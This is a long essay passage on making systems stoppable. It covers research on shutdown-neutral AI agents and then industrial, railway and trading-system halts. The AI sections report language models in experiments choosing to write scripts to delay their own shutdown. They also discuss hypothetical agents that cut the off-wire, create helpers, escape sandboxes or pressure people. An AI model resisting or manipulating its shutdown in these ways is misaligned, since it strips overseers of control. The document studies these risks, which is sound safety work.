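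Some critics doubt that the gaps in the agent's preferences would last. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a system with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them, as two people who disagree about pizza toppings can both gain by agreeing on a rule. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers part of this with a decision rule that keeps such an agent from being led into a sure loss, so the agent doesn't need to complete its preferences to avoid exploitation. Only experiments can settle whether a trained agent would follow that rule.

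### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests of a training method on very simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. The agent faces the same task many times and gets less reward each time it picks a run length it has already picked. It gets the most reward by varying the length at random and doing the task as well as possible within each length.

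In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on grids that each held coins of different values and a button that delayed shutdown. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always picks the same run length, to 1, for one that splits its choices evenly between two. On new grids, agents given ordinary training scored 0, while those trained with the new method scored about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. To the researchers' surprise, the neutral agents also collected more of the coins available in their chosen run length than the ordinary agents did, by 11 and 17 percent in the latest figures.

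In April 2026, the group also reported near-perfect neutrality in a language model. Some of those early results turned out to depend on the order in which the options appeared, so the researchers reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October, gives the new results for four models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 written scenarios. In a typical scenario, the model can deliver a better or worse analysis and be shut down after 50,000 or 100,000 steps. On 500 scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They also almost always picked the better piece of work.

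A harder test measured whether the models would give something up to change when shutdown happened, a choice the training had never covered. In one scenario, a model summarizing a legal case has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, which gives a summary scoring 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, which gives a summary scoring 9. If it spends time writing a script to manage its own running time, the chance of an early shutdown falls to 25 percent, but the scores drop to 1 and 7. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximizes the average would write the script, and a neutral one would not. The researchers later added 300 scenarios in which interfering raised the average only slightly. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to interfere.

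| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutrality training | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training clearly has an effect, and it does not seem to work just by making answers more random. Random answers would pull the interference rates toward 50 percent, but two of the models fell below that on the small-gain test. As the theory predicts, the neutral models also still interfered in 95 to 100 percent of answers when interfering improved the work at one or both shutdown times and worsened it at neither.

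Every model still interfered in at least about two thirds of its answers on the main test, which is far too often for a safety mechanism. The test also used written multiple-choice questions, in which no model could actually delay anything. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers. They hope neutrality will be easier to train reliably than good values, because a trainer can always observe how long a run lasted, but they have not yet tested this.

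They also concede, in a reply to a reader, that same-length preferences guarantee nothing about other agents. The agent would create helpers if doing so looked good enough for every possible run length. They answer that an exact copy would also be neutral, and that producing a version without neutrality would take a separate training process. A neutral agent also would not give up anything to hide such an effort, so people would have a fair chance of noticing it.

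### Absolute priority for the shutdown command

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, takes a more direct approach and puts obedience to the shutdown command above everything else the agent values. Any finite bonus for obeying would be too small if the agent had enough tasks left. If obeying is worth 100 and each order the purchasing agent places is worth 10, the agent obeys when five orders remain but ignores the command when eleven do. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus a good result is no better than infinity plus a bad one, so the agent would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

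The solution is for the agent to rank options first by whether they follow the current command, and to consider the quality of its work only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an agent never blocks a shutdown that the human has ordered, never causes one that the human has not ordered, and otherwise judges its work normally. They recommend building this ranking in because learning it from examples of human choices is unreliable. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns to prefer whichever was more common, stopping or continuing.

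They leave how to build the ranking into a real system to future work. Their model also leaves out time. The human has already given or withheld the command when the agent chooses, so the proof doesn't rule out an agent that cuts the wire beforehand. One could extend the priority to future commands, but then no amount of useful work would justify even a one-in-a-million chance of missing a command. Soares and colleagues had warned about this sort of agent, which wastes resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

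*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes giving an agent an absolute duty not to interfere with its shutdown button and another to comply when someone presses it. The first duty covers the period before the command. The agent would still prefer to keep running, so it would have a motive to look for loopholes, and designers would have to state both duties precisely and train them in thoroughly.

### Shutdown as the agent's main goal

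Conitzer suggests making shutdown the agent's main goal. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter described an agent that seeks a shutdown state, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent would shut down immediately if it could. Conitzer therefore makes shutdown difficult to reach and gives the agent a secondary goal of being useful if it cannot shut itself down.

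The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any ability that worries the developers can escape it and reach an off switch just outside. For example, if they worry about the agent gaining free access to the web, they can set up a public page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, and tell the agent about the page. An agent that is too weak to get out does its job, while one that has become dangerous switches itself off. Developers have long used tripwires to detect dangerous behavior, but most agents have reason to avoid them, whereas this one has reason to set them off because doing so lets it shut down.

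The obvious danger is that a shutdown-seeking agent will do serious harm to get itself shut down. It might threaten or manipulate people until they do it, or destroy a great deal in the process. It might also create other AI systems first to keep it off, or spend months quietly arranging the world so that its attempt cannot fail. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), consider manipulation a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues did, and note that an agent with access to its own off-button will just push it. But the agent is only useful while it can't reach the button, which is also when it has a reason to pressure people.

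Conitzer also warns that the arrangement might work for years, until people depend on the system for their survival, and that the agent might then find its way to the switch. To reduce this risk, any route out of the inner sandbox should be one that an agent finds either immediately or never.

Conitzer also gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI if four conditions hold. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must press the switch immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

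The last condition depends entirely on people. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and Conitzer fears a race over who will accept the most risk. Developers could reasonably continue if they first studied the shutdown and learned something reassuring, but if they just make the switch harder to reach, they defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

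### What a willing agent cannot provide

Even if one of these designs worked perfectly, somebody would still have to know when to shut the system down. Carey and Everitt want an agent to keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown when it would help, but people can misread good information or be tempted to let the system run. Perez likewise separates the technical ability to stop a system from the evidence that justifies stopping it and the question of whose knowledge counts.

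An agent that accepts shutdown also needs a way to verify who is giving the order. Orseau and Armstrong's agent responds only to signals its designers choose, such as a digitally signed message. Without such a check, an agent that puts shutdown commands above everything else would also obey an impostor.

An agent designed to accept shutdown must also know what shutting down involves. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should release its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep part of the agent running for days. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot shuts down. Most agents will need a similar arrangement, which designers can't provide by choosing the agent's goals.

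All these designs also work only in systems whose developers adopt them. A rival company can skip the training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train the disposition out. Stopping those systems requires a mechanism that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

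## Emergency stops in factories, chemical plants and railways

Engineers have been stopping dangerous machines without the machines' cooperation since the nineteenth century. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, and a chemical reaction only through its thermodynamics. Stopping either safely is still difficult, because cutting the power can make things worse and the equipment or people meant to trigger the stop may fail first.

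### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, calls an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes robots whose arms stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop.

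Each category has a drawback. After a category 0 stop, the arm may coast, and a gripper that needs electricity will drop the door. A category 1 stop avoids the coasting, but only if the motors and their controls still work. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly, but a motor that still has power can move again if its controls fail. The robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* offers a choice between categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

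An emergency stop must be simple enough for a frightened person to use. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for the emergency stop function, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once the machine has stopped, no start command may take effect until someone resets the emergency stop by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

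The person at the emergency stop button should not have to weigh the consequences of pressing it, so the designer has to work out in advance how quickly the machine should slow down, which stop category it needs and in what order its parts should shut down. For example, if a grinding machine holds metal parts in place with an electromagnet, an emergency stop that cuts power to the magnet could release a part that is still moving. ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and does not accept one as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

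### Shutting down a chemical plant

In a chemical plant, cutting the power can cause the accident the halt was supposed to prevent. A reactor may hold material that is hot, under pressure and partway through a reaction. If the cooling pumps stop along with everything else, the reaction continues and the heat builds up. Operators may instead have to use what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, in which they stop the feed first and keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down.

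Plants have several layers of protection. An operator who sees an alarm may be able to correct the problem. If not, an automatic shutdown takes over. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case the shutdown also fails.

Engineers call the automatic layer a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from those that run the plant from day to day, so that one fault does not disable both. Suppose the pressure in a reactor should never exceed 20 bar. A sensor sends its readings to a dedicated computer. As long as the pressure is below 20 bar, the computer supplies a current that keeps the feed valve open against a spring. If the pressure goes above 20 bar, the computer cuts the current and the spring closes the valve.

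This arrangement is fail-safe, because a broken wire or a power cut also removes the current and closes the valve. According to Perez, most plants work this way, although the relevant standard does not require it. The disadvantage is that a brief electrical fault can stop a plant that was running normally, and restarting it has hazards of its own.

### How often a shutdown system fails when needed

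Fail-safe design does not cover every fault. A sensor can stick at a normal reading, and a valve that has not moved for a year can seize open. These faults stay hidden until a test or an emergency reveals them, so the reliability of a shutdown system depends heavily on how often people test it.

Suppose that one channel, meaning a sensor with its logic and valve, develops hidden failures at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, and that people test it every *T* years and repair whatever they find. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is about λ*t*. Averaged over the whole interval, the chance that it will fail when needed is

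λ*T*/2.

With yearly tests this is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5 percent. With monthly tests it is 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4 percent.

A second channel that can shut down the plant by itself also helps. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.3 percent with yearly tests. This is slightly more than 5 percent of 5 percent, because the chance of having failed peaks for both channels at the same time, just before the test.

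But failures are often not independent. The same residue may clog two sensors of the same model, or one technician may calibrate both of them wrongly. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both, the chance of failure becomes

(0.9λ*T*)²/3 + 0.1λ*T*/2,

which is 0.27 + 0.5 percent, or about 0.8 percent with yearly tests. The common causes now account for most of the risk.

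| Arrangement | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 0.4% |
| Two independent channels | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures with a common cause | 0.8% | 0.04% |

With these figures, a single channel tested every month is more reliable than a realistic pair tested once a year. Adding a third channel of the same kind to the yearly pair would lower the chance of failure only from 0.8 to about 0.5 percent, because the common causes would disable that channel too. Making the second channel different would help more, for example by having it measure temperature instead of pressure.

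Extra channels also cause more false alarms, because if either of two channels can stop the plant, a false reading from either one will stop it. Many plants therefore install three sensors and shut down when any two agree. With three independent channels tested yearly, this system fails when needed about 1 percent of the time, because there are three possible pairs and, for each pair, a 0.33 percent chance that both channels in it have failed. That is worse than two channels that can each act alone, but a single false reading no longer stops the plant.

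These figures assume that the test finds every fault and leaves the channel working. Technicians often have to bypass a shutdown system to work on it, and they may forget to remove the bypass. If that happens after one test in a hundred, and nobody notices until the next test, it adds about one percentage point to the chance of failure, raising it from 0.4 percent to about 1.4 percent for the single channel with monthly tests.

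### The alarms at La Porte

A disabled safeguard helped start the events that killed four workers at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) traces them to maintenance that spring, when workers bypassed an interlock that should have automatically closed a water valve. Nobody restored the interlock. In November, water got through the valve and diluted a raw material, which forced the unit to shut down. During the shutdown, water also entered a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, and in the cold weather the two formed an icy plug.

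Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. They also opened valves into a waste-gas pipe to give the chemical room to expand. Early on November 15 the plug cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste-gas pipe. High-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. The operators had seen such alarms many times and blamed the usual cause, a harmless liquid that they regularly drained from the pipe by hand. Someone, probably the shift supervisor, went to drain it. Methyl mercaptan came out of the valves instead, and the supervisor died.

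Between 3:24 and 3:26, three gas detectors set off alarms in the control room. But gas alarms had gone off 32 times in the previous 17 hours because clearing the pipe had released small amounts of the chemical. Staff were also used to its smell of rotten cabbage, which people can detect at concentrations thousands of times lower than the legal limit. The operator at the control panel was concentrating on the pressure and did not realize that a major release was under way.

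The alarms appeared only on that panel, and the building had no lights or sirens to warn people inside. When a worker there radioed for help at about 3:30, three others ran in without breathing equipment. She and one of the three died, as did his brother, who went in after him.

The means of stopping most of the release were available from the start, but control room staff took about 40 minutes to recognize the emergency. Staff turned off the pump feeding the leak about three hours after the release began, and closed the emergency valve on the storage tank after seven hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes that staff might have worked out what to shut off much earlier from the falling level in the tank, but nobody looked at those readings until hours into the response.

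More sensitive detectors would probably not have helped, since people were already ignoring the ones they had. Even a false alarm that doesn't stop anything makes people less likely to believe the next alarm.

### An attack on the shutdown system itself

Testing and duplication work best against faults that arise by chance, but attackers can also target shutdown systems. In 2017, attackers gained control of the shutdown system meant to protect a Saudi petrochemical plant from a catastrophe, McMillan reports in *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Their malware, which investigators named Triton, could reprogram the safety controllers. An analyst told McMillan that its code dated back to June 2016 and that the research behind it must have started months earlier.

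The plant shut down in August 2017 and nobody was hurt. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* presents this as a success, since the controller detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state as designed. Perez emphasizes that investigators discovered the malware only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Both descriptions are fair. The fail-safe design turned the attackers' mistake into a harmless stop, but they might not have repeated that mistake in another attempt.

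The reliability arithmetic is little help against an attacker who can reprogram a safety controller. That attacker can probably reprogram every other controller of the same type, so nearly all the failures would have a common cause. A routine test may also miss the problem if the altered controller still responds normally. The best protection is a layer with no software in it, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets high enough, whatever commands a computer has sent to the rest of the plant.

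### How shutting down a locomotive released its brakes

In July 2013, a disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, was caused by people halting a machine for good reasons and by the approved method. An engineer working alone had parked a train for the night on a slope about seven miles above the town. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million liters of crude oil. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, holding the train on the slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force, but the seven hand brakes the engineer had applied supplied only about 48,600. The rest came from the locomotives' air brakes, which could supply 215,500 pounds at full pressure.

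The engineer tested the hand brakes without first releasing the locomotives' air brakes, so the train would have passed the test even with no working hand brakes. The investigators' measurements suggest that setting a dozen more hand brakes on the tank cars would have been enough to hold the train and would have taken about nine more minutes.

Later that evening, the lead locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers. The fire went out, the rail traffic controller heard about the condition of the train, and everyone left. But the locomotive had been running the compressor that maintained air pressure in the brakes, and the engineer had already shut down the other four locomotives. Air leaked from the system, as is normal, and the pressure fell by about one pound per square inch (psi) a minute. By 12:58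 a.m. the air brakes were supplying only 97,400 pounds of force. The hand brakes brought the total to 146,000 pounds, just less than was needed to hold the train, and it began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the middle of town at about 1:15. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

The locomotives' air brakes were the reverse of fail-safe, because they needed pressure to stay on. The train also had a second set of air brakes, which the engineer had released before leaving. In this set, each car has its own reservoir of air, and a valve applies the car's brakes when the pressure drops in a pipe running the length of the train, so a burst pipe will stop the train. But the valve reacts only if the pressure drops fast enough. When the Transportation Safety Board of Canada let the pressure in a test car's pipe fall by 80 psi over 75 minutes, the brakes never came on.

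The locomotive also had a device that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding. On most locomotives, this device also applies them when someone switches off the electricity. A previous owner had connected the device on this locomotive directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters opened the breakers. Five of the eight locomotives the investigators tested had the same defect. No rule required the device to apply the brakes when it lost power, so nobody checked whether it did.

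By the time the train moved, the pressure in its brake pipe had fallen to 32 psi. Railways cannot rely on emergency brakes below 40 psi, so the brakes were probably already unreliable before there was any movement to detect. The locomotives broke away from the tank cars and came to rest on an uphill stretch in the eastern part of town. An hour and a half later, with their air brakes empty, some of them rolled back toward the center.

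Regulators responded by restricting how a stopped train may be left. Perez reports that Transport Canada ordered railways not to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. For a train on a hill, the safe state must need no power and no attention, and someone has to check that the train is in that state.

### Stopping one train among many

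Stopping a train can also be dangerous, because other trains are following it. Railways divide a line into sections and use signals to allow only one train into each at a time. If a train stops unexpectedly and the signals cannot warn the driver of the train behind, that train may hit it.

The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which Perez consulted, set out how to warn approaching trains when a train stopped on the line. The guard at the rear had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, unless there was a nearer signal box, and fix detonators to the rail. These are small explosive charges that go off when a wheel passes over them. The guard placed one a quarter of a mile behind the train, one at half a mile and three at the full distance, so that an approaching driver would hear the first explosions in time to brake.

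A driver who heard a detonator had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The line might be clear, but the guard might also be injured or a lamp might have gone out, and the driver could not tell which. Assuming danger would delay the train by a few minutes if the line was clear and prevent a collision if it was not. A fail-safe valve works on the same principle, closing whenever it loses the signal to stay open.

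The railway required engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry detonators on duty so that they, as well as signalmen, could give the warning. Any of them might be the first to come across an obstruction.

The procedure suited slow trains. Walking three quarters of a mile takes about fifteen minutes, and faster trains need even more room to stop. Railways came to rely on radios, telephones and a wire with a clip at each end. The signaling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails. When the crew of a stranded train clips the wire across both rails, the system registers that stretch as occupied and turns the signals behind the train to danger, without anyone having to receive a message or make a decision.

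Where a train stops also matters to the people on board. On modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers can get out safely instead of being stuck in a tunnel on a smoke-filled train. But passengers may not know that anyone has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023, around 100 passengers got themselves out of a train at Clapham Common in a similar incident. The alarms worked as intended both times, but nobody told the passengers that they had.

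### Stops that people do not use

People may not use a stop even when it is safe, obvious and within reach. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This single case is weak evidence that people can learn to see a stop as something they are allowed to use.

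Transit authorities have reason to hesitate before advertising escalator stop buttons, because a sudden stop can make people fall. Washington's authority once kept its buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. False alarms also disrupt railways. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

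Trained professionals also fail to stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, and climb away to try again, which is called a go-around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study which found that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. These pilots have the authority and the means to stop, and a rule for when to do it. But most of the landings they continue presumably end without an accident, and each safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary.

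Clearer authority can help when the person who notices a danger isn't allowed to act on it. After a 2012 refinery fire, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the right to order one. Clearer authority would help pilots less, because they already have it. Aviation uses automated warnings that are difficult to ignore, but the crew still decides what to do. A chemical plant's safety instrumented system operates without a human decision, as do the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too fast for people to react.

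## Trading systems that had to be stopped: Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash

Trading software can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong with it. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, left a faulty program connected to the market for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalizing the firm, traces the loss to one server that a technician had missed.

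### The eighth server

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The firm stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a function that counted the shares it had traded to determine when to stop. Knight moved that function in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server had been missed.

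From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and set off Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

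Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router or displayed on the monitoring screen. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large ones were coming from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, which is often sensible, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code to handle the flagged orders, so those seven servers began to malfunction like the eighth.

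The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm knew how to build an automatic halt, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a loss limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

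### A time budget for a halt

Knight's loss can be written as a simple product. If a system does harm at a rate *r*, the total harm before a halt takes effect is

*H* = *r* × (*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_execute + *t*_confirm).

The four times are how long people take to notice the problem, decide to halt the system, carry out the halt and check that it worked. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, taking five minutes to decide would have cost about $50 million, and taking 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million. If the other three steps had taken a minute each, the totals would have been about $80 million and $330 million.

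An automatic limit removes most of the decision time. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than one second. Even if the router had taken ten seconds to respond, the loss would have been under $2 million.

The loss rate is an average, and people's actions can change it. If each faulty server loses money equally fast, a repair that spreads the fault from one server to eight multiplies the loss per minute by eight. The final loss also depended on what Knight got for the shares afterwards, since Knight would still have held them after disconnecting the router.

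The budget also helps staff decide whether to halt before anyone is sure that something is wrong. Suppose *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *C* is the cost of a needless halt, and checking takes *t* minutes. Halting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and checking first has an expected cost of *prt*. If a needless halt would have cost Knight $5 million (an invented figure) and checking took five minutes, halting at once would have been better whenever *p* was above about 9 percent. If checking took 30 minutes, the threshold would have been below 2 percent. Staff who could see huge positions in an account with a $2 million limit had far stronger evidence than either threshold required. For an AI agent, *r* might measure leaked records or mistaken orders instead of dollars, and may be much harder to estimate in advance.

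### The Flash Crash

Knight could have ended its crisis by disconnecting one router, but no single firm could have stopped the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, because it came from many firms' programs interacting. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

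Share prices were already falling that afternoon on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, which also took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

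High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling too, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. This raised the trading volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. Because the program aimed to sell nine percent of the volume, a burst like that would call for it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, even though the high-frequency traders had absorbed only about 200. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

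By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and the number of offers to buy had fallen more than 99 percent since the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not execute them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). More buyers came forward, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

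The regulators treat this as evidence that a pause can work, and the timing supports them, though nobody can know whether buyers would have returned anyway. The recovery was incomplete at first. FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders stood behind those prices than before. The pause broke the feedback loop but did not stop the fund company's program, which had helped start the loop and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose.

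### Many small halts at once

Trading in individual shares became more chaotic after the futures market had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that people could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to pause, but when many paused together, some shares had almost no buyers left.

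Staff at these firms then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much they had lost and whether their systems could cope. Some switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and they could follow only a few shares by hand. A manual fallback that works on an ordinary day may be too small for an emergency.

Meanwhile, orders to sell at any available price kept arriving. They met "stub quotes," absurd prices that firms posted only because exchange rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. But during the crash, firms didn't know which trades would stand, and some feared that a cancellation would undo one half of a paired trade and leave them exposed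 on the other. A promise to reverse mistakes can discourage people from helping in an emergency if they don't know which mistakes it covers.

US exchanges had a circuit breaker, a mechanism for halting the whole stock market, but it did not trigger that day. The first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which covers 30 large companies, and the index fell about 9 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the fund company started selling at 2:32.

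### The controls that followed

Regulators responded at three levels. At the firm level, the SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it looks mistaken or duplicated, or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

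The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that mentioned only "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

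Exchanges introduced a five-minute trading pause for any individual share whose price had moved 10 percent within five minutes. They later replaced it with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

The third change was to the market-wide circuit breaker. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of exchanges and trading firms, describes how the breaker's thresholds have changed since the crash of October 1987.

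| Adopted | First halt | Highest threshold | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (12%) | 400 points (19%) | Rising share prices made the point values too easy to reach |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | Both halts occurred on October 27, 1997, after falls of 4.5% and 7.2% |
| 1998 | 10% | 30% | No halt in the Flash Crash |
| 2012 | 7% on the S&P 500 | 20% | Four first-level halts in March 2020 |

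Thresholds set in points became stricter every year without anyone intending it, because the index was rising and the same number of points was a smaller share of it. The thresholds are now percentages, and the exchanges recalculate the corresponding index levels daily. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and each threshold can stop trading only once a day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

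All of the more than 9,000 listed US shares and funds halted in good time during the four market-wide halts of March 2020, early in the pandemic. The futures exchange in Chicago was slower. Its staff listened in on a conference call and halted the related futures by hand, about a minute after each trigger. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. The exchanges rehearse the procedure four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wants the most important trading firms to take part at least once a year.

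### Selling before the halt

China introduced a circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 percent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day (Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies [BOFIT], 2016). Both halts occurred that first day and again on January 7, when the index reached 7 percent only one minute after the first halt, according to the German broadcaster DW. The January 7 trading day lasted 29 minutes (Cendrowski, 2016), and the market was halted for about half of that time. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

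Critics said the thresholds were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). A spokesman for the regulator replied that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but conceded that it had done more harm than good. In the American halts of October 1997, the second threshold was also close to the first and closed the market for the day, and traders may have hurried to sell after the first halt, before the second threshold was reached.

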